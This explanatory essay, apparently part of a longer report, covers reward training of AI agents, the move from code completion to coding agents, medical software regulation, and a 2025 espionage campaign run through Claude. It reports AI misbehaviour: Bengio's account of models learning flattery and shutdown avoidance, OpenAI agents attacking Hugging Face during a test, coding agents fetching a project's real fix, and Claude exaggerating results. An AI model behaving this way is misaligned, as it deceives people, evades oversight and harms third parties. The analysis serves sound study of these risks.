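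Moonshot AI generated training questions automatically, including many that the model could hardly answer without tools. It rewarded the model for the outcome of each attempt. In a correct attempt of $T$ steps, step $i$ received

$$r \times \gamma^{\,T-i}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the outcome and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step of a correct ten-step attempt would earn 0.63, and the first step of a correct 30-step attempt only 0.23. This teaches the model to prefer short routes to an answer. A user who later types in a question neither chooses that preference nor sees it.

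Both companies reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Moonshot AI credits reward training with almost all of Kimi-Researcher's rise from 8.6% to 26.9%. But it does not state whether the model had the same tools when it scored 8.6%, so some of the gain may come from access to the web. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gives a score of 26.6%, against 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o1. This comparison is weaker because deep research used a version of a newer model, o3, and had a browser and a programming tool.

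OpenAI's safety report *deep research* describes how another model graded the product's answers during training, comparing them with known solutions or, for open-ended questions, a list of criteria. Where the grader was mistaken, training would have favoured the answers it scored highly over better ones.

Developers have since trained models to do more of what wrappers used to do. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a Moonshot model trained by reward to create sub-agents and divide a task among them. Training updated only the coordinating model, not the sub-agents, partly because it is hard to tell which of many agents contributed to a success.

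### Retraining someone else's model

Groups other than a model's original developer can also train it this way. *SFR-DeepResearch* (2025) applied this kind of training to several open-weight models, using only synthetic data. The best of them, a model with 20 billion parameters, scored 28.7% on Humanity's Last Exam.

*Feynman-0 Flash* (December 2026) describes a newer case from BenchFlow, which makes the physics benchmark FrontierPhysics. BenchFlow started with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, and trained it by reward on research tasks that physicists had written. The training ran in mini-SWE-agent, the wrapper of about 100 lines. BenchFlow then compared the trained model with the original on five benchmarks.

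| Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | After BenchFlow's training |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics (physics research) | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research in several sciences) | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.5% | 89.8% |

The table probably overstates the effect of the training. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the original model's score came from a run in a different wrapper with an 8-hour limit, while the trained model had 24 hours. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the original model ran with its reasoning turned off. BenchFlow used the same set-up for both models' GPQA scores, and the gain was only 0.3 points. FrontierPhysics has 56 tasks, so 7.1% means four solved tasks.

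There is better evidence that the training carried over to other subjects. When BenchFlow ran both models in the same set-up on Terminal-Bench-Science, the trained model solved six tasks that the original did not, five of them outside physics.

The best hosted models are still far ahead, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 33.3% on FrontierPhysics. Even so, a company other than the developer of GLM-5.3-Flash could change which actions the model tends to take. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't assume that a base model or a cautious chatbot will remain one after release.

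### Whether reward training creates ability

Yue and colleagues tested whether reward training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them better at problems they could already solve. They gave each model up to $k$ attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

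The table shows the scores of one 7-billion-parameter model as Yue and colleagues trained it on competition mathematics. The scores are for problems it did not see in training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did nearly three times as well with one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more problems with many attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems that include pictures. In one set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23.

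Lucky guesses do not explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. Wrong programs also seldom pass all their tests by luck.

The training method helps to explain the pattern. A common version generates a group of attempts at the same problem and gives attempt $i$ a weight of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

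where $\text{std}$ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt fails, no reward differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success, this happens 92% of the time. Reward training thus mostly strengthens what the model already does now and then.

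AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and became better than any human. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference between it and language models to the number of possible actions, which is vastly larger in language than in Go, so a language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. It needs a base model to guide it towards sensible attempts, but this also keeps its output close to what the base model would write. AlphaGo Zero also used search to give its network a better choice to imitate at every move, while a language model in this kind of training learns only from its own attempts and a score at the end.

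Later experiments show how small the change from reward training can be. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a base model and its reward-trained version on 120 competition problems. The base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The score rose to 18.4%. When the only change was to make the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, it scored 13.2%.

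A few tokens can matter this much because the base model continues from each borrowed token, so an early one can redirect the whole answer. The trained model had to run at every step to supply these tokens, and simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" to prompt a second look, did not work as well. Still, the base model could carry out most of the reasoning, but it often failed to make the right choice at certain points.

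Some researchers think Yue and colleagues would have found new abilities if they had trained for longer or on other tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly brings out existing ability, while sustained training also adds a modest real improvement in reasoning. Its test used 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

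In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the clearest case for new ability. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had seen. The model learned to shorten strings of letters one rule at a time. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a".

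Next, Abdulsalam and colleagues rewarded the model for reaching the right final letter. They also limited its output, so that on harder problems it could not write out every step and had to find shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". Before reward training, the model solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single steps at around 12,500, so a shorter experiment would have missed them.

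The result also held in a language model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logic circuits. After reward training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts on four levels of 40 problems each. Before that training, it rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts.

Learning these shortcuts does seem to count as a new ability, because combining known steps into a method one has never used before is a large part of what people mean by learning a skill. One could object that the output limit made the problems artificially hard and that the model already knew the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that it already knew the component steps. When they changed the initial training so that the model saw fewer shortening steps in a row, reward training never reliably produced shortcuts.

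Yue and colleagues suggested that agents might learn more from reward training, because they get new information as they act. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions and the reward-trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

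A comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy to imitate worked examples for the same practice questions, and it solved only 73. The rewarded model could solve nine questions that the imitating one could not, while the reverse was true of only one.

However, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied two trained agents that worked with images and text, and found little evidence that access to tools consistently let them solve more problems. The agents often called tools for problems they could already solve without them.

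The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on the task. Reward training makes success more frequent on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and it may add new behaviour on tasks near the limit of what the model can do. The experiments above fit this quite well, but most of them used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The leading companies train far larger models by reward for much longer, so new abilities may be more common in those models.

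This dispute bears on where the dangerous capability comes from. If reward training mainly draws out ability the base model already has, then publishing the base model while withholding the trained agent does little to keep the capability from others. Someone with the base model could retrain it, or run it many times and keep the attempts that work. If long training instead creates ability, the training is a separate source of danger that a developer or regulator could limit.

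Even if reward training only draws out abilities the network already has, it can make an agent much more dangerous. A person who can check answers to a mathematics problem can discard 255 failed attempts, but an agent that sends a fraudulent email or changes a company's database often gets only one attempt, and its failures may alert someone.

### How imitation and reward could instil goals

Reward training can also change what a model tends to do with its abilities. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio described how models could acquire goals at each stage of training.

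During the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and Bengio argues that this imitation also reproduces those goals. For example, people often write about staying alive and controlling their circumstances, so a model may reproduce such behaviour without being asked.

In the second stage, developers reward the model for reasoning to correct answers, for completing tasks with tools, and for behaving in ways that human raters, or models trained to predict their ratings, rate highly. This makes the rewarded behavior more likely. The rewards stop when training ends, but Bengio writes that the system behaves "as if rewards were still coming". It picks actions that would have scored well, including in situations its developers never considered.

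The gap between what developers want and what they reward would then explain several kinds of misbehaviour. Raters often prefer flattering answers to true ones, so models learn to flatter. An agent can't complete its task if someone shuts it down, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Bengio expects such behaviour to get worse as models become more capable, because a better optimiser finds more ways to get what training rewarded.

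Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses, and some are better supported than others. Flattery is common in ordinary chatbots, and its link to raters' approval is straightforward. It is harder to establish that a model works out the effects of its actions and picks the ones that serve a goal. The model could instead have learned many habits that usually earned rewards, without anything that resembles the planner's rule. The two would look alike on familiar tasks, but in new situations a planner would find new ways to reach the goal, while a bundle of habits would often do something useless. Either could explain why the coding agents downloaded a project's real fix from the web.

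In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI saw the worst behaviour when agents had a lot of time to spend on tasks that might be unsolvable. One would expect this if training had rewarded success but not stopping, although a single incident can't show how much of the persistence came from the rewards and how much from the instructions or the test itself.

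### What is left when the wrapper is gone

If Moonshot AI took Kimi-Researcher's model out of its loop and put it in a plain chat window, the model might still answer a question by writing a request for a web search, but no program would run it. The model could not open pages, execute code or continue for 23 steps. Removing the loop is a protection that works whatever the model has learned, because it takes away the model's means of acting.

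Removing the wrapper leaves the policy ($\pi$ in Zhu's equation) in the model's parameters. Anyone who can run the model can connect it to a new wrapper, which doesn't have to resemble the old one. BenchFlow trained its model in mini-SWE-agent and ran its agent benchmarks in Claude Code, a very different wrapper, and the model still solved tasks there that it had not solved before training. The wrapping claim is therefore stronger for reward-trained models, because the resulting agent has already practised on a great many tasks, unlike one made from a base model.

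Some tendencies come from training and don't depend on a wrapper. In Yudkowsky's example of the patient, the tool was dangerous because it chose its words for their effect on the reader. A chatbot trained on raters' approval partly shares this problem. It doesn't need to calculate how the reader will react, because training has already favoured the kinds of answers that raters liked, so it is not goal-neutral even when it only gives advice. The restriction claim is therefore weaker for today's chatbots than for a pure predictor. Even without a wrapper, a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can do harm by influencing their decisions.

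A new goal in the prompt also does not replace the old training. The swindler's instructions set the model's task, but a preference learned in training, such as for short routes or for answers that a grader would accept, may affect how the model carries out any task. In the advertising shop, by contrast, changing $U$ replaced the whole goal.

To change the tendencies themselves, a developer has to retrain the model or go back to the base model. The base model would be much less useful as an agent, and according to Bengio it would still have some goals from the people it imitates. His proposal, Scientist AI, leaves out such rewards from the start.

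Firm limits outside the model remain useful in the meantime. Even Tobin, who thinks models usually find better solutions than programmers do, recommends human-written rules for anything a model must never do, such as touching a particular database. Such a rule blocks the action whether it stems from a user's request, a planted instruction or a habit from training.

Trained tendencies can also be protective. OpenAI trained deep research on safety examples as well as browsing tasks, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may keep refusing them when someone else builds software around it. This helps most with hosted models, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away.

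## How code completion products became coding agents

Agents are expensive to train and run, but companies build them because customers pay more for finished work than for advice. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argued in 2016 that this commercial pressure would make AI that only advises hard to sustain. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, is a good test of his argument. It suggested the next few lines of code in 2021 and was doing whole tasks in the background by 2025. In medicine, by contrast, the law has kept many products advisory, although it has begun to loosen.

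### From the next line to a whole task

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, announced Copilot on 29 June 2021. The first version was a predictor inside a text editor. A model from OpenAI proposed a continuation of the code, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing. Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that a small group of testers had access, that hundreds of GitHub developers used Copilot every day, and that GitHub planned to charge for it. A year later, GitHub began selling it to the public for $10 a month.

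| Date | What Copilot did | What a person still approved |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Suggested the next lines | Each suggestion |
| December 2023 | Answered questions and drafted code in a chat window, now on general release | Whatever the programmer copied into the project |
| February 2025 | Edited several files and ran commands in the programmer's editor | Commands, and the finished changes |
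| May 2025 | Took an assigned task and worked on it in the background | Automated build and release steps, and the finished changes |
| October 2025 | Also revised changes that people had proposed | Adding the revisions to the person's own work |

The biggest step came on 19 May 2025, when GitHub (2025) released the coding agent as a preview. A user assigns the agent an issue (a description of a bug or a wanted feature). The agent explores the code in its own cloud environment, makes changes, runs the project's tests and submits the work for review as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that take effect only when someone merges them into the project. A programmer who might have accepted fifty suggestions one at a time to fix a bug in 2021 could now assign the bug to the agent and read one pull request.

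According to TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*, GitHub let the agent write only to a branch (a separate copy of the code) that it had created, and the person who gave it a task could not approve the result. GitHub also required human approval before the agent's changes could trigger the automated steps that build and release software.

GitHub first offered a preview of the agent on its $39 plans, and a month later made it available by default in all of a user's repositories, or code projects. By 26 June, GitHub had extended it to the $10 plan and to students, teachers and maintainers of open-source projects. After complaints and suggestions from users, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced in August that the agent would respond only when someone with permission to change the code mentioned it by name, so people could discuss its work without the agent acting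 on their comments. In October, GitHub let the agent revise people's own pull requests, but it had to put its revisions in a separate pull request for the person to accept.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in July 2025 that 20 million people had used Copilot, and in January 2026 that it had 4.7 million paying subscribers. In February 2026 GitHub began letting some subscribers assign tasks to Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in the same way. GitHub's service sets the rules about branches and merging, so they can stay the same whichever model does the work.

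### What agents earn compared with chat

Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025. 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June. An outside tracker put it at $15.1 billion in August, when growth had slowed to about 5% over four weeks. OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, grew about 21% over the same period and had 20 million weekly users.

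Few people use Claude as an ordinary chatbot. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT. Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in spring 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). The annualised totals in the table come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

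| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast share of US internet users using its chatbot in 2026 | 5.4% | 36.6% |
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Annualised revenue, July or August 2026 | $65 billion (reported) | Over $40 billion |

So the company with about a seventh of the forecast chatbot audience had 1.7 times the revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* attributes Anthropic's growth to businesses' demand for Claude's coding abilities. The figures in Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing fit that explanation. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October,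 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

These revenue figures don't cleanly separate agents from chat. Claude Code brought in a little under a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue last summer. Direct access to the models brought in more, and buyers use it both for their own agents and for programs that only answer questions. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), but businesses also buy chat subscriptions.

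Chatbot and agent products are also merging, so someone who opens the app for advice now has an agent available in the same window. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) reports that the Codex app became the ChatGPT desktop app in July, and that by October Codex and OpenAI's agent for office work together had more than 40 million weekly users. Anthropic also has an office agent, Claude Cowork, which reads files and operates other programs. Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that in September the company began combining Cowork with its chatbot, so that users can go from a question to a long task in one conversation.

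Outside programming, there is less evidence that people will pay a lot for agents. Rijo notes that users of Anthropic's business plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that when software gets cheaper, companies may build more of it, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's staff had moved from chatbots to agents by June, but they are not typical customers because they work for the company that makes the product.

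### People as the slow step

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* contains an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic argument starts with customers, who want directions only to reach a destination and would rather not drive there themselves. A tool leaves the last part of the work to a person, who is slow and expensive compared with software.

The essay uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how much this matters. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time a job needs, and the machine's share of the job becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

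$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

This can't exceed $1/h$, however large $s$ gets. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast.

Suppose a software change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review. Skipping the review would save 20% of the time, and few careful companies would think that worth the risk. If an agent writes the change in ten minutes, the job takes two hours and ten minutes, and skipping the review would save 92% of that time. The temptation to skip it is far greater, even though the review takes no longer than before.

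People may also stop contributing much to the program's decisions. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that from about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. By then, removing the person could make the play better as well as faster.

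Branwen acknowledges that removing people has drawbacks, citing Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost money faster than its staff could work out what was wrong. Branwen also concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Eric Drexler, a longtime researcher of advanced technologies, disagreed in 2019, arguing that specialised tools would outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

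Sales in 2026 support Branwen's argument, at least in programming, where the most successful new products are general-purpose agents. A more recent version of the argument, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, cites company statements from 2025 to show that developers were building agents because users and investors wanted them. OpenAI's chief executive predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year. His forecast is weak evidence because he was selling the product, but the later revenue and user numbers are much stronger evidence.

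Copilot's history only partly fits the economic argument. GitHub stopped requiring programmers to approve individual lines, which took up their time at every step. It still has them approve finished changes, even though this is now a larger share of the work. One likely reason is that an agent's patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, so review is still worth the time. Unlike fast trading, programming also lets an agent work for an hour on a separate copy of the code, without affecting anyone, before a person decides whether to accept the result.

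### Faster coding and finished software

If people are the slow step, agents should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. The revenue and user figures can't show whether this has happened, because they don't measure either amount.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how large the gap could be. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work on a new release, and an agent makes it three times as fast. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing with users, takes as long as before. The team could then finish only about 36% more releases in the same time.

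Counting lines of code or pull requests would therefore overstate the value of agents, especially if much of the new code is of little use or belongs to projects nobody intends to release.

A company that triples its coding speed but gets only 36% more releases will look for the delay, find it partly in human review, and be tempted to automate review too. Reviewers who stay may also read less carefully as the queue gets longer, in which case their approval would still be required but would be a weaker safeguard.

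### Agents that choose what to learn from

Branwen claims in the second part of the essay that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. A tool learns from whatever data people give it, whereas an agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiments to run. It can also use the same skill to improve the design of the next AI.

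A toy problem shows how much the choice of data can matter. Suppose a drug works above some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and each test reveals whether one dose works. A learner that receives tests at random doses needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ tests to locate the threshold to within $\varepsilon$. A learner that chooses its doses can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, so it needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tests. Getting within 1% takes seven tests instead of roughly a hundred, and getting within 0.1% takes ten instead of roughly a thousand.

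Branwen argues more generally that an agent can always decline to act, so it can do anything a tool can do, and does better when acting helps. This assumes, as the essay notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The argument also covers only how well the two could perform, not the cost of training the agent or the damage it does while learning.

The bigger weakness is that the essay counts too much as an action. Its examples include attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input, and programs that tune a network's settings during training. A weather model can use both without being able to send an email or having any goal for what happens in the world. A predictor that selects its own training examples from a fixed archive has a little more freedom, but far less than an agent that runs experiments in a laboratory. Much of the evidence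 for the second part therefore supports better-designed predictors just as well as agents.

The history of language models gives Branwen's argument mixed support. Their broad abilities first came from predicting huge collections of existing human writing, a method closer to his tool than to his agent. Training on their own attempts then made them much more reliable at long tasks, although researchers disagree about how much new ability it creates. The expert-trader example supports Branwen more directly, because that model lacked the results of its own trades.

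AI developers now rely on agents for their own research. In July 2025, an OpenAI researcher who had used an agent to train a better version of itself said the team was working hard to automate its own job (*Aren't AIs just tools?*). Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

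Branwen predicted this, but it shows that agents are useful for *building* AI, and the AI they build could still be a predictor. A developer could use agents to choose the data and run the training, then release only a model that answers questions. That would keep some of the advantage of agents without selling them, but the risk would move inside the company, where powerful agents would still be at work.

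### Why much medical software still only advises

US law gives makers of medical software a reason to leave decisions to a clinician. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device and is therefore exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, and it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

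The rule changes the costs and benefits in Branwen's economic argument. A program that prescribes by itself may save a doctor's time, but its maker takes on the cost and delay of regulation. A program that shows a doctor its reasons can reach the market sooner. Software that reads a scan and only reports what it finds is still a device, because a mistaken reading can do harm even if a doctor is the one who acts on it, so the exemption doesn't simply separate tools from agents.

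The agency also recognised that a reviewer may not actually check the software's suggestions. In its 2022 guidance, it withheld the exemption from software for urgent decisions, partly because people in a hurry tend to accept what a computer suggests. This is similar to Branwen's point about the slow human, but here the lack of time leads to stricter regulation of the software.

Some software now does more than advise. Utah has let an AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for people with chronic conditions. Renewals are a cautious place to start, because a doctor has already decided to prescribe the drug.

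A regulator could gradually remove the doctor from new prescriptions. For example, a state could require a doctor to approve each of an AI's first 100 prescriptions before it took effect, and to review the next 400 after they took effect.

For the first 100 patients, the system would be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. From the 101st patient on, `execute` would replace `report`, although the predictor might be exactly the same.

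If the doctor found no serious mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 without a mistake, the limit would fall to 0.6%. That may be good enough for a mild skin cream, but the same schedule would be far too short for a drug that can kill, where a mistake in every 200 patients would be terrible. Restricting the AI to a short list of mild treatments would therefore probably improve safety more than the first 100 approvals, because it would limit the harm from mistakes that the checks miss.

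### Restraint by choice and restraint by law

A company that alone chose to sell only predictions would give up a lot of money. Dropping Claude Code would have lost Anthropic nearly a quarter of its annualised revenue last summer. Lorica notes that many of Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a long contract to end, and that models less than about six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out most forms of slowing down unless the whole industry slows down too.

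A prediction-only company might achieve little by giving up the agent loop in its own products, because its customers could build one around the predictor themselves. GitHub, for example, built the first Copilot around a model supplied by OpenAI. To keep customers from building agents, the company would also have to police how they used the predictor's answers.

A legal restriction applies to every competitor, so a company that complies doesn't lose its customers to one that doesn't. It works best where the action requires the help of someone the law already regulates. An AI that prescribes needs the state's permission, because a pharmacist can't fill a prescription written by an unlicensed program. Programming has no equivalent of the pharmacist. Anyone can let an agent change their own code, and a law against it would be very hard to enforce on a private computer.

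Even where the law has such control, companies still face commercial pressure and ask the regulator for exceptions. That can still be an improvement, since the regulator can demand evidence before a company removes each approval step and limit what the agent may do afterwards. GitHub removed the approval of individual lines when it judged its product ready, and it didn't have to show anyone outside the company that this was safe.

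## The 2025 espionage campaign and the limits of a prediction-only service

A company that sells only text can't stop customers from using its model to build agents, but it may notice harmful use and refuse further service. Anthropic did so in September 2025, when it found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had built a wrapper around Claude and was using it to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic could step in because Claude is a hosted model. Developers lose that option when they publish a model's weights (its parameters) or someone steals them, and they lose part of it when a competitor trains a new model on the old one's answers.

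### Three turns of a text-only loop

Suppose a customer wants to put the date at the start of the file names of 200 holiday photographs. The customer has written a short program that sends text to a service and gets text back.

1. The program sends the goal and asks for a single command. The service returns a line of text, which is a command for listing the files in a folder. The program runs the command on the customer's computer and gets 200 file names.
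2. The program sends the goal again, together with the first command and the 200 names. The service returns a command that reads the date stored in one photograph. The program runs it and gets "14 June 2025".
3. The program sends everything so far. The service returns a command that reads the date in every photograph and adds it to the file name. The program runs it, and all 200 files have new names.

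The supplier's computers received text and returned text three times, and never handled the photographs. The supplier couldn't have prevented what happened by removing tools from its service, because the service had none.

The supplier can still see the file names and the date, because the program has to send its results back in the prompts. The supplier also knows which account sent each prompt, and when. If the second prompt arrives half a second after the first answer, a program almost certainly sent it.

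The supplier can't see whether the program ran the commands, whether a person approved them first, or whether the results are real. A customer testing the program on invented file names would send much the same text. The supplier also can't see any steps that the customer sends to another company's model. Many customers build agents for ordinary work, so automated prompts are weak evidence of misuse, and the supplier has to look for signs of a harmful aim.

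A service that gave only the probability that a statement is true would be harder to turn into an agent. The customer's program could still draw up 20 possible commands at each step and ask how likely a competent assistant would be to choose each one. A 30-step task would then take 600 questions instead of 30, and the program would need a way to generate the commands. The restriction would make an agent slower, more expensive and easier to notice, but not impossible.

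### The campaign against about 30 organisations

The main account of the espionage campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group's wrapper combined Claude Code with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Several copies of Claude worked at once, while an ordinary program tracked their progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Most of the hacking tools were free programs that security testers commonly use, and the group's own code mainly connected them to Claude.

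The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data.

People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

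If the longer reviews went with the longer runs, people accounted for about 3–5% of the operation's time. By Amdahl's law, removing them would have made it only about 5% faster. The group also needed people to check Claude's work, because it often exaggerated, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

The campaign therefore had the safeguard that Karnofsky wanted from a tool, a person who reads the plan before anything serious happens. This didn't protect the victims, because the people approving each step wanted the intrusions to succeed. Human approval guards against a system that does something its user doesn't want, but somebody else has to be able to refuse when the user has bad aims.

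Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved the programs that flag suspicious use and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

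The bans worked only in part because some intrusions had already succeeded. The group also seems to have handed its access to some networks to other teams, and closing a Claude account does not end that access. A banned user can try to open another account or turn to a different company.

Withdrawing Claude Code would probably have achieved less than banning the accounts. The group could not have built Claude, but it could already write software to coordinate many copies of a model, and free wrappers do about as well as commercial ones on most coding tests.

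### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also questioned whether Anthropic had discovered and stopped a largely autonomous attack.

Anthropic's report doesn't give outsiders enough information to settle this. It names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. It also presents no evidence for the campaign's link to the Chinese state.

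The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain whether it is a share of commands, hours or something else. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. Several requests per second show that a program was sending the prompts, but not how many of the choices came from Claude and how many from the group's own program, which managed the phases of the attack.

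Anthropic had mixed incentives. A dramatic account draws attention to what its model can do, and the report ends by recommending AI for cyber defence. But Anthropic also admitted that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had made things up.

The most important claim here is that a customer built a system around a hosted model for a harmful purpose, and that the supplier discovered this from its own records and cut the customer off. That claim is plausible even if people did half the work.

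### If the group had downloaded its model

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer would have had no prompts to read or accounts to ban, and couldn't have warned anyone. The targets would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

The developer couldn't have recalled the model either, and training it to refuse harmful requests would have been weak protection. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models in 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people with the weights can often undo such training easily, and refusals hardly interfered with the tests.

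Companies that rent out computers running open-weight models have some control, since they can also watch for misuse. But their customers can move to another company or to a private machine, and price is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The latter two are open-weight models.

The loss of control also makes these models useful to honest people. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a supplier, and no supplier can take it away or change it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article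 considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

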